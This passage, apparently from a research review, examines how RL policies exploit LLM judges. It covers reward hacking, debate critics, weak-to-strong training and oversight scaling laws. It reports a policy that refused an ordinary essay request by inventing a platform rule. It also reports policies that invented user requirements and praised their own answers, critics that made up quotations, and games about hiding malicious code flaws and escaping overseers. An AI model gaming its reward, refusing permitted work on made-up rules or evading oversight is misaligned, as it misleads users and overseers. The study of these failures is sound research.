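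Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was about the same with or without a KL penalty, so adding one had the same effect as stopping earlier. They warned that their curves might not hold for more capable policies that actively manipulate the reward model.

### Judges that only give a score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated this design with newer models. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold model, which scored answers to a wide range of instructions with whole numbers from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to predict those scores.

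The researchers trained two kinds of judge. A *non-reasoning judge* learned to write only the score. A *reasoning judge* first learned to copy gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and score, then trained with GRPO, which rewarded it for scoring close to gpt-oss-120b. If gpt-oss-120b had given an answer 9 and the judge gave it 7, the judge earned 1 − 2²/81, or about 0.95. GRPO mainly reduced malformed outputs, from 5–10% of verdicts to less than 1%. Because of the cost, the largest reasoning judge had 8 billion parameters.

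Three policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, then trained against the judges for up to 1,200 GRPO steps. The reward was the judge's probability-weighted average score, as in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. To measure progress, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 instructions they had not trained on.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Based on gpt-oss-120b's evaluations, all of them ended in severe reward hacking. Larger judges generally raised the peak and delayed the decline, as in the earlier study, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it.

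Liu and colleagues tried two remedies with that judge. One was a KL penalty on the Llama policy, with four weights from 0.001 to 0.1. The policy exploited the judge in much the same way at every weight, even the heaviest, which was more than twice the weight in *DeepSeekMath*. The other remedy was to have gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each instruction. The judge used these rubrics both in its own training and while training the policies. They made the judge agree with gpt-oss-120b more closely, but the policies still exploited the judge.

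### Invented usage rules

The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. The scores that gpt-oss-120b gave the policies trained with them kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Policies trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge still got worse late in training, though less severely than those trained with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

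When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the Llama policy trained by the 4-billion-parameter judge refused. It claimed that a platform rule prohibited writing essays, made up the text of that rule, and declared its refusal correct. The researchers read 100 of its answers and found the same strategy throughout. gpt-oss-120b treated the invented rule as real in its reasoning about the essay request and gave the refusal a score of 9.

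After early experiments produced answers written to manipulate the judge, the researchers had already added a warning about such answers to the judging instructions, along with a direction to score them very low. They then rewrote the instructions several times to target this exact pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to recognise it.

The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and slightly below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, which include programming and mathematics, it scored only 39.1%. The two Qwen policies did worse on this benchmark.

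These results are evidence against the judges because the high scores came from a weakness that the small judge and gpt-oss-120b shared. In reward hacking, the training judge's score usually rises while the reference judge's score falls. Here both rose, so comparing the scores would not have caught a chat model that refuses ordinary requests. A small judge trained to imitate a stronger one can inherit its weaknesses, which makes the stronger judge a poor choice for measuring the results. Using an unrelated judge may not be enough either, since GPT-4.1 had no part in the training and also gave the policy high scores.

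This problem matters especially for safety judges because refusing is often the right answer to a harmful request. A guard that checks only for harm would correctly label the refusal to write the essay safe, so the policy model would not need to invent a rule. A judge that also assesses whether a refusal was justified needs the rules that apply. With the real safety policy in its instructions, it could check the rule cited in the answer, but Alloula and colleagues found that judges mostly keep to what they learned in training.

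A separate refusal label might work better. The Qwen team's hybrid reward and Lee and colleagues' reward for harmless prompts both penalise refusals, regardless of the stated reason. A guard should easily detect an answer that opens with a plain refusal. This is an inference, because Liu and colleagues used neither safeguard and did not train a policy specifically for safety.

### Longer reasoning and copied reasoning

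The researchers also varied how much the judges reasoned and how they learned to reason. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 test answers, and what happened to the policies it trained. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Unlike Cohen's kappa, this version of alpha counts large differences in score more heavily than small ones.

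| Judge (billions of parameters) | How it judges | Agreement | Policies, as scored by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (14) | score only | 87.8 | severe reward hacking |
| Qwen3 (14) | score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | similar reward hacking |
| Qwen3 (8) | copied reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | worse reward hacking than at medium effort |
| Qwen3 (8) | copied reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | better than low effort, worse than high |
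| Qwen3 (8) | copied reasoning, high effort | 89.3 | high scores |
| Qwen3 (4) | copied reasoning, high effort | 85.9 | high scores, by inventing rules |
| Qwen3 (4) | reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 85.1 | reward hacking |
| Qwen3 (8) | reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 86.0 | reward hacking |

The 8-billion-parameter judge wrote an average of 43 tokens of reasoning per verdict at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high. More reasoning led to closer agreement and better-scoring policies. The low-effort judge was also trained on fewer examples, about 125,000 compared with 165,000 for the other two, which may explain a small part of the difference.

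Reasoning alone was not enough to prevent exploitation. Two judges learned to reason through GRPO without seeing gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and policies exploited them much as they exploited the non-reasoning judges. A Qwen3-4B that reasoned but had no training as a judge also produced only limited improvement.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge benefits from detailed supervision of its reasoning as well as its final scores. But a judge that copies more of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning could also share more of its weaknesses. Policies trained with that judge would then score well with gpt-oss-120b whether or not their answers improved. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because gpt-oss-120b both supplied the reasoning and scored the policies' answers. Human ratings of those answers at each level of effort could separate them.

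### Conflicting results from creative writing

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that reasoning judges usually trained worse policies than *answer-only* judges. The judges, Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, read two stories and chose the better one. The researchers trained answer-only judges directly on the correct choices and reasoning judges with GRPO, which rewarded correct choices. They then used the judges to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by online DPO, the update Tan and colleagues used during pretraining.

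The reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on votes on Reddit stories. Its choices matched those votes on 79% of the test pairs. It labelled the smaller judges' training data and compared the trained policies' stories. The researchers converted those comparisons into Elo ratings.

On fixed pairs of stories, the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But training with the answer-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. Their average lead was 126 points, enough to win about 67% of direct comparisons. The lead was statistically distinguishable from zero in five of the eight settings, although the calculation did not account for variation between repeated runs.

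The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges without having them copy the reference judge's reasoning, and judges trained that way also failed in the other study. The team did try training a 4-billion-parameter judge to copy reasoning, but from an ordinary Qwen3-32B instead of the reference judge. It reached only 64.7% accuracy, compared with 83.2% when trained with GRPO.

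In both studies, the judges most like the reference judge trained the top-scoring policies. One reference judge reasoned and the other gave only its choice, so each may have favoured policies from judges that worked the same way. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility for their own results. A different judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42, which is too close to half to show that either policy was better.

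The answer-only policies also had problems. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best checkpoint began with the same line. Longer runs might also have changed the ranking, because most ratings covered only about 460 training steps, and the Llama policy that invented rules improved sharply only after about 700.

### Judge size and policy size

Raychev and colleagues also varied the sizes of the judge and the policy. The table shows how the reference judge rated a 4-billion-parameter policy trained by different judges. Each figure is the average for the five highest-rated checkpoints from one run.

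| Judge size (billions of parameters) | Answer-only judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1513 | 1488 |
| 14 | 1630 | 1437 |

The policy's rating was 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge, so making the judge larger than the policy still helped, at least when the judge did not reason. Among the reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

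Across all 16 runs, doubling the size of the judge was associated with a gain of about 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. Doubling the size of the policy was associated with gains of about 176 and 119 points, respectively. These are rough averages from a few runs, and they do not show how a team should divide a fixed amount of compute between the judge and the policy.

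Larger policies reached higher ratings, but with a reasoning judge they started to decline sooner. Against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320. The two smallest policies were still near their best at the end. A policy's peak rating alone can make a judge look safer than it is, because a team may not know when to stop training. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its reference rating fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings use different scales, so only their directions can be compared.

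Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made little difference. Their policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance from the starting policy. They compared only two policies and measured this distance rather than the number of steps, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

### Why agreement on fixed data does not predict training results

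A team choosing a judge will usually compare candidates on a fixed set of answers. In the reasoning study, this would have favoured the wrong judge. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, 89.7, but its policies still ended in reward hacking. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had an agreement of only 85.9, but gpt-oss-120b rated its policies highly. Neither judge trained a useful policy, and the agreement scores didn't predict that either.

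A judge can also become more accurate but give a worse reward. Raychev and colleagues trained policies with several checkpoints of the same reasoning judge. The checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

Fixed tests miss errors on answers that ordinary models rarely write. Suppose one ordinary answer in 10,000 cites an invented usage rule. A random test of 738 answers would have about a 7% chance of containing at least one. The trained policy can write such an answer every time, so the judge's error can determine the outcome of training even if it barely affects the test score.

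Agreement with reference judges still helps to rule out very weak judges. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 policies on medical, legal and financial questions, with judges that checked answers against rubrics. Three frontier models served as reference judges. LFM2, a 24-billion-parameter judge, had an F1 of only 0.54 on the hard medical questions, and a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained by it finished well below its starting score.

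Among better judges, agreement was a less reliable guide to how well the trained policy would score. On the same questions, Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters and Qwen3-8B both had an F1 of about 0.76. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the Gemma judge scored 0.34, the same as one trained with a larger Gemma judge that had an F1 of 0.83. With Qwen3-8B as judge, a policy that started from Qwen3-8B collapsed and scored below the untrained version. The study does not identify the cause.

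*RewardBench 2* (2025), a widely used test of reward models, similarly warns that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for good training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on that benchmark poorly predicted which reward model trained the better policy, and that accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set was a better predictor.

Matching the test prompts to the policies' training prompts has limited benefit. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the test answers and the training prompts came from the same collection, yet agreement still did not identify the best judge. The test answers came from models that had not trained against any of these judges, so they probably contained few of the patterns that the policies later learned.

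### Reasoning in safety judges

Tests of guard models give little reason to expect reasoning to make them more accurate. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model on the same safety data with and without written reasoning. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Regenerating the reasoning changed the verdict on only about 5% of inputs, which suggests that the verdict was usually fixed before the model wrote any reasoning.

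Guards that reason first and guards that don't can be equally accurate without being equally easy to exploit. In Feng and colleagues' tests, refusal phrases misled the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which reasons first, more often than Qwen3Guard of the same size, which does not. But the sentences that Zhou and colleagues added hardly affected gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, another guard that reasons first. These models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. None of these studies trained a policy against a reasoning guard.

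### What reasoning costs

It is much clearer that reasoning slows a judge down than that it helps. In *RealGuard*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the speed of several guards in the same set-up. The table shows the speeds of two 8-billion-parameter guards, and how long each would take at that speed to judge the 76,800 rollouts in one of Lee and colleagues' runs.

| Guard | F1 on answers | Tokens per verdict | Time per verdict | Time for 76,800 verdicts |
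|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 81.0 | 285 | 792 ms | 16.9 hours |
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 81.3 | 12 | 64 ms | 1.4 hours |

Lee and colleagues' whole run took about six hours on one GPU, so a reasoning guard at this speed would take nearly three times as long as the training. A team could shorten the wait with more GPUs or larger batches, but it would still need the extra computation. *RealGuard* also introduces a guard that reasons in its internal numerical states instead of words. The 8-billion-parameter version takes 57 ms per verdict, and its average F1 across three safety tasks is about one point higher than GuardReasoner's.

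The reasoning judges that copied gpt-oss-120b needed even more compute. Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the judge. A full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge alone used roughly 3,840 GPU-hours.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge to compare answers in pairs. Eight rollouts form 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long as with a judge that scores one answer at a time. The resulting Llama policy scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing and 86.2% on its hard prompts, nearly matching o3 on both. It did so by adding requirements the user had never made and repeatedly praising its own answer. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as genuine and marked down the other model's answer for not meeting them.

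## Do policies outgrow judges that are weaker than they are?

A judge usually stays fixed during training while the policy improves, so a policy can start out less capable than its judge and end up more capable. Two accounts describe how this affects the reward. In the *gap account*, exploitation depends on how capable the policy is relative to the judge, so it gets worse as the policy catches up with the judge and overtakes it. In the *judge account*, exploitation depends on the judge's accuracy, regardless of which policy it scores.

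If the gap account is right, a small judge may be good enough for a small policy, but the team has to replace it as the policy improves. If the judge account is right, an inaccurate judge is a poor choice for any policy, and an accurate one stays useful even after the policy becomes stronger than it is. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check final answers without a judge.

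### Learning from a weaker model

A model trained by a weaker one can end up better than its teacher. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the best-known example, from Burns and colleagues (2023), in which GPT-4 learned from the much weaker GPT-2's labels and outperformed GPT-2 on a range of language tasks. A common explanation is that the stronger model already has most of the knowledge it needs, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. Scattered errors in the labels then do little damage, but the stronger model can still learn errors that follow a pattern.

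Studies of this effect, such as *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), compare a weak supervisor, a strong student trained on the supervisor's labels, and a *strong ceiling*, a model of the student's size trained on correct labels. The *performance gap recovered* is the share of the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling's that the student closes. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling 80% and the student 75%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap.

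A weak supervisor's errors matter more in reinforcement learning than in this kind of training. GPT-2 labelled a fixed set of examples, but a policy in reinforcement learning can write more of whatever its judge wrongly accepts.

### A policy that overtook its judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a policy on competition mathematics that overtook its judge early on. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both closed models from Google DeepMind. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself, and the policy started slightly below that.

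The judge read each solution without seeing the correct answer and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of votes in favour. The researchers used correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded the policy directly for matching them.

The policy's accuracy on validation problems peaked at 72.6%, about six points above the judge's own, then fell while the reward kept rising. The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth also declined steadily. The policy had learned to insert commentary that imitated the judge or another participant, and about 90% of its solutions contained such commentary when training was 30% complete. It also declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

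So the policy surpassed its judge, but the improvement did not last. Without correct answers to check against, a team would have seen only the rising reward and could not have known when to stop training.

The researchers then handicapped the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited it faster. This result fits the gap account and the judge account equally well, because the handicap both widened the gap and made the judge less accurate.

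Training on a fifth of the problems also sped up exploitation. A policy rewarded for correct answers gained much less reward on new problems than on its training problems, while the difference was small for a policy rewarded by the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's errors are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. They warn that even a few problems on which the judge can be fooled might therefore affect the policy's answers much more widely.

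### Training with a critic

Kenton and colleagues' remedy was *debate*. After the policy writes a solution, a second copy of it acts as a critic and argues that the solution is wrong. The judge reads both before voting. If six of the eight votes favour the solution, the solution earns 0.75 and the critique earns 0.25. Solutions and critiques both update the same model. After training, users see only the solutions.

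| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6 |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.7 |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3 |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

The usual measure of weak-to-strong learning instead starts from the supervisor's score, which here is the judge's 66.7%. By that measure, the policy recovered about 56% of the gap to training with correct answers when it had no critic, and about 76% when it had one.

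The two-point gain in peak accuracy is small, and the calculation behind it overstates its certainty by treating several answers to the same problem as independent. Accuracy and the judge's Matthews correlation also stayed near their peaks for many more steps, which is the more useful result. Slower learning could explain part of this longer plateau, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. It is a less obvious explanation for the higher peak.

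The reward also overrode the instructions given to the policy and the critic. When the researchers told the policy to give wrong answers, training with the judge brought its accuracy back to roughly the usual peak, with or without a critic. They told the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution.

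### The critic's own exploitation of the judge

Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in their post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that in early experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed as a result. Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but a short critique may leave out the explanation a weak judge needs to understand a subtle mistake.

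Even with the limit, the critic sometimes relied on emphatic formatting and quibbles about a problem's wording. Against the handicapped judge, it often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the policy write a rebuttal partly made up for that judge's weakness, bringing the policy's accuracy nearly to the level it reached with the normal judge and a single critique. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge.

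Other debate experiments have had mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that debate training raised judge accuracy by four percentage points, while training one model to persuade the judge without an opponent gave no such benefit. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment with a Qwen3 policy. The policy's solutions became more accurate, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections, so the judge's verdicts got worse.

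A separate test suggests that the judge limits what a critic can achieve. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with correct answers as the reward, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, possibly because the judge's votes were noisy or seldom changed.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a policy trained for long enough will exploit any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the training counteracts this. If so, a narrower capability gap or a more accurate judge would only delay the exploitation. Their experiments did not include a judge much stronger than the policy, so this is still a hypothesis.

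### Which judges benefit from a critic

A critic helps only if the judge can use its feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this without training any model. In five pairings, a stronger model answered programming or visual logic problems and a weaker one judged the answers. In the baseline, the stronger model also defended its answer. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons.

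The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. The last column gives the share of reviewed transcripts with a right verdict in which the judge checked the answer itself. The first figure is the share without a critic, and the second is the share with one.

| Judge | Model that answers and criticises | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked for itself (%) |
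|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +15.7 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +14.0 | 88 → 91 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-122B | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99 → 98 |
| gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | +1.4 | 82 → 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-35B | −0.2 | 67 → 53 |

The two prompts tested with Qwen3.5-35B gave different gains. The changes for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B are too small to distinguish from zero. In the three pairings where debate helped, it cut the judge's false-pass rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected correct answers. Later rebuttals brought no improvement beyond the critic's opening statement.

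In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking always occurred together, these five pairings cannot show whether either would be enough alone.

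Qwen3-4B is the only judge here in the size range of most small safety judges, and it did not benefit from a critic. That is a reason to be cautious about adding one to a small open judge, though a stronger critic or training the judge to check critiques might change the result.

### Separating the gap from the judge

An experiment to distinguish the two accounts needs pairings of policy and judge for which they predict opposite results. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, using GRPO with no KL penalty. The judges were eight open general-purpose models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge received a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and was asked whether the solution's final answer was right. The reward was based on the probabilities the judge gave to "yes" and "no".

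The judges differed in how many wrong answers they accepted before training, so Wang measured how much of the remaining room for error the policy used up. This is the *fooled fraction*:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

When the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored the smaller policy during training, its false-pass rate (the share of wrong answers it passed) rose from 0.265 to 0.86. The judge initially rejected 73.5% of wrong answers, so the rise of 59.5 percentage points was about 81% of the largest rise possible (0.595 / 0.735).

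The table shows all 12 pairings. The later false-pass rates and the fooled fractions are averages over steps 101 to 150. The last column gives the policy's accuracy on 200 held-out problems before training and at step 150.

| Judge (billions of parameters) | Policy (billions) | Judge's AUC at the start | False-pass rate | Fooled fraction | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 0.5 | 0.740 | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
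| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 1.5 | 0.677 | 0.56 → 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.61 → 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 0.5 | 0.844 | 0.27 → 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 1.5 | 0.808 | 0.36 → 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 0.5 | 0.885 | 0.16 → 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 1.5 | 0.873 | 0.22 → 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 0.5 | 0.762 | 0.45 → 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.33 → 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 1.5 | 0.697 | 0.54 → 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.61 → 0.44 |
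| Llama 3.1 (8) | 0.5 | 0.842 | 0.28 → 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.33 → 0.30 |
| OLMo 2 (1) | 0.5 | 0.759 | 0.43 → 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
| OLMo 2 (7) | 0.5 | 0.829 | 0.27 → 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
| Qwen3 (0.6) | 1.5 | 0.702 | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.61 → 0.47 |

No policy's average accuracy rose by more than four points at any stage, and average accuracy fell sharply under the weakest judges. When the same training used correct answers as the reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges were at least partly responsible for its weaker results. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with that reward.

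Judges that were more accurate at the start tended to be fooled less. The correlation between a judge's starting AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69. The correlation between the capability gap and the fooled fraction was weaker, at −0.30, and its uncertainty range included zero.

Wang planned two comparisons in advance, each between pairings for which the accounts make different predictions. The gap was the judge's AUC minus the policy's accuracy, both in log-odds so that differences near 0 or 1 count for more. By this measure and by relative size, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy was further behind its 3-billion judge than the 1.5-billion policy was behind its 7-billion judge. The gap account therefore predicts that the smaller policy would take at least as long to exploit its judge, and exploit it no more deeply. Instead, the smaller policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 after about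 26 steps and ended at 0.82, while the larger one took 90 steps and ended at 0.41.

The other comparison also contradicted the gap account. The smaller policy was further behind the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge than the larger policy was behind the 3-billion-parameter one, yet it reached the same point in about 19 steps, compared with 37 for the larger policy.

This evidence favours the judge account but does not settle the question. Twelve pairings were too few to show that AUC predicts exploitation better than the gap does, especially as many share a judge or a policy. AUC is also an imperfect predictor. The 3-billion Qwen judge and the 8-billion Llama judge had almost the same AUC with the smaller policy, but their fooled fractions were 0.82 and 0.67. Judge size is no better a predictor across families. Among the 7- and 8-billion judges, the fooled fraction was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67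 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo 2.

Only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than its policy, and it does not settle the question either. It has about 40% of the larger policy's parameters but solves 58.5% of the held-out problems, nearly as many as the policy's 61%, so it was hardly weaker in skill. The natural comparison is the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, which had a similar AUC. The policy exploited the smaller judge no sooner than the larger one and to about the same extent. But the fooled fraction for the larger judge was already 0.97, which left almost no room for a worse result. The two judges also come from different model generations and use different prompt formats.

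### Fluent wrong answers

The policies in this experiment fooled their judges with ordinary solutions that contained a mistake, not with empty phrases or odd symbols. In one example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted a solution that correctly worked out how many pictures three people had drawn (5, 8 and 28) but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Wang classified the first error in 220 accepted answers. In 127 the method was wrong, in 54 the arithmetic was, and in 28 the policy had misread the problem. In nearly every pairing, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter on average than those that didn't, so the policies weren't fooling the judges by writing more.

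Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same kind of exploitation when Qwen3-4B was both the policy and the judge. The model scored its own answers to GSM8K problems and was then trained with DPO to make the accepted answers more likely. The instructions kept the policy from reasoning before it answered, which held its accuracy to about 20%. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy had not improved.

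These errors also fooled judges that had no part in the training. The false-pass rate rose from 48% to 57% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from 76% to 92% for a 12-billion Gemma model, and from 57% to 77% for a 14-billion Qwen model. When Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all had to accept an answer for it to pass, 55% of the wrong answers still passed. A larger judge or a panel may therefore miss the same errors as the small judge used in training.

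When Zhou had the judge, Qwen3-4B, solve the problems itself, it got 93% right, so it was capable of catching nearly all the wrong solutions. Yet its false-pass rate was still 72% when the prompt told it to recompute each answer. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing cut the rate to 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's solution throughout. Apparently, plausible solutions had been influencing the answers the judge reached.

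So a judge can be far better than its policy at a task and still judge the policy's answers poorly. Having the judge answer the problem first helps only if it can do the task. On programming problems, this reduced the judging errors of an 8-billion-parameter model but slightly increased those of a 1.7-billion-parameter one, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

Zhou also derived a limit on how much a judge can overstate a policy's success. The share of answers the judge accepts can exceed the share that are correct by at most the share that are wrong. At 20% accuracy, the limit is 80 percentage points, and Zhou measured an overstatement of 73.5. When the policy could reason before answering, its accuracy was about 84% and the overstatement was 8.6 points. The room for exploitation therefore shrinks as the policy's actual accuracy improves.

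### Why the studies conflict less than they seem to

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", while Wang's planned comparisons suggest that the gap in strength between judge and policy is not the main factor. But the studies cover different ranges of that gap. Kenton and colleagues' policy overtook its judge, whereas all but one of Wang's judges were at least as large as their policies. Neither study rules out the possibility that exploitation depends mainly on the judge's accuracy while the judge is stronger, then on the gap once the policy is much stronger.

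The two studies also changed different things. Handicapping the Gemini judge changed both its accuracy and the gap, so we can't tell which one mattered. Wang varied them separately, but used judges that answered yes or no without reasoning and policies that had little to gain from training. Any of these differences might explain why accuracy first rose in one study and barely moved in the other.

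The accounts may also overlap, because a judge's accuracy depends on whose answers it scores. All four of Wang's judges that scored both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, had an AUC of 0.844 with the smaller policy and 0.808 with the larger one. Better policies may make mistakes that are harder to spot. But the fooled fraction was lower for the larger policy with three of the four judges, so a lower AUC did not consistently lead to deeper exploitation.

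To separate the accounts, researchers could train a series of policies against one fixed judge, from much weaker than the judge to much stronger, and measure the judge's accuracy on each policy's answers. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, too few to show whether exploitation speeds up beyond some point.

### What is different about safety

No single number describes the gap between two models, because being good at a task is different from being good at overseeing it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured both abilities in four games. In each game, one model played an overseer and another tried to defeat it. They gave every model separate Elo ratings for the two roles, as in chess, so that the overseer's chance of winning was:

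$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

*E_G* is the overseer's rating and *E_H* is its opponent's. The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal and about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind. The researchers then measured how each rating changed with general ability, using the models' scores on a public chatbot ranking.

The effect of general ability depended on the game. In a debate game and a simulated escape attempt, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better opponents. In a game about hiding a malicious flaw in a program, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, because more capable attackers were more likely to write a flaw that worked. Their working flaws were no harder to detect than those written by less capable models.

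The researchers used these trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points higher in general ability, assuming the best number of intermediate overseers.

| Game | Estimated success (%) |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7 |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5 |
| Hidden flaw in a program | 10.0 |
| Simulated escape | 9.4 |

The debate figure is less impressive than it looks because a judge would be right half the time by guessing. The researchers also assigned the models their roles through prompts and trained none of them, so the figures are weak evidence of what a policy would learn from a reward.

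Safety judging probably varies just as much. For some requests, recognising harm takes less skill than producing it. A small judge can identify a threatening letter, or instructions for an obvious crime, without being able to write either well, so a policy could become a much better writer than the judge without making the harm harder to detect. For other requests, the judge needs at least as much expertise as the policy. It may have to determine whether a chemical procedure would work, whether a drug dose is dangerous, or whether a program contains a hidden flaw. A more capable policy could then write harmful answers that the judge mistakes for harmless ones. This is an inference from the nature of the tasks, because none of these studies trained a policy for safety against judges of different strengths.

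Zhou's limit can help the team because a policy can answer nearly any harmful request safely by refusing. If 97% of answers to harmful prompts are safe, the judge can overstate safety by at most three percentage points. The unsafe 3% may still include the most serious harm, and a reward that penalises refusals on harmful prompts could increase that share.

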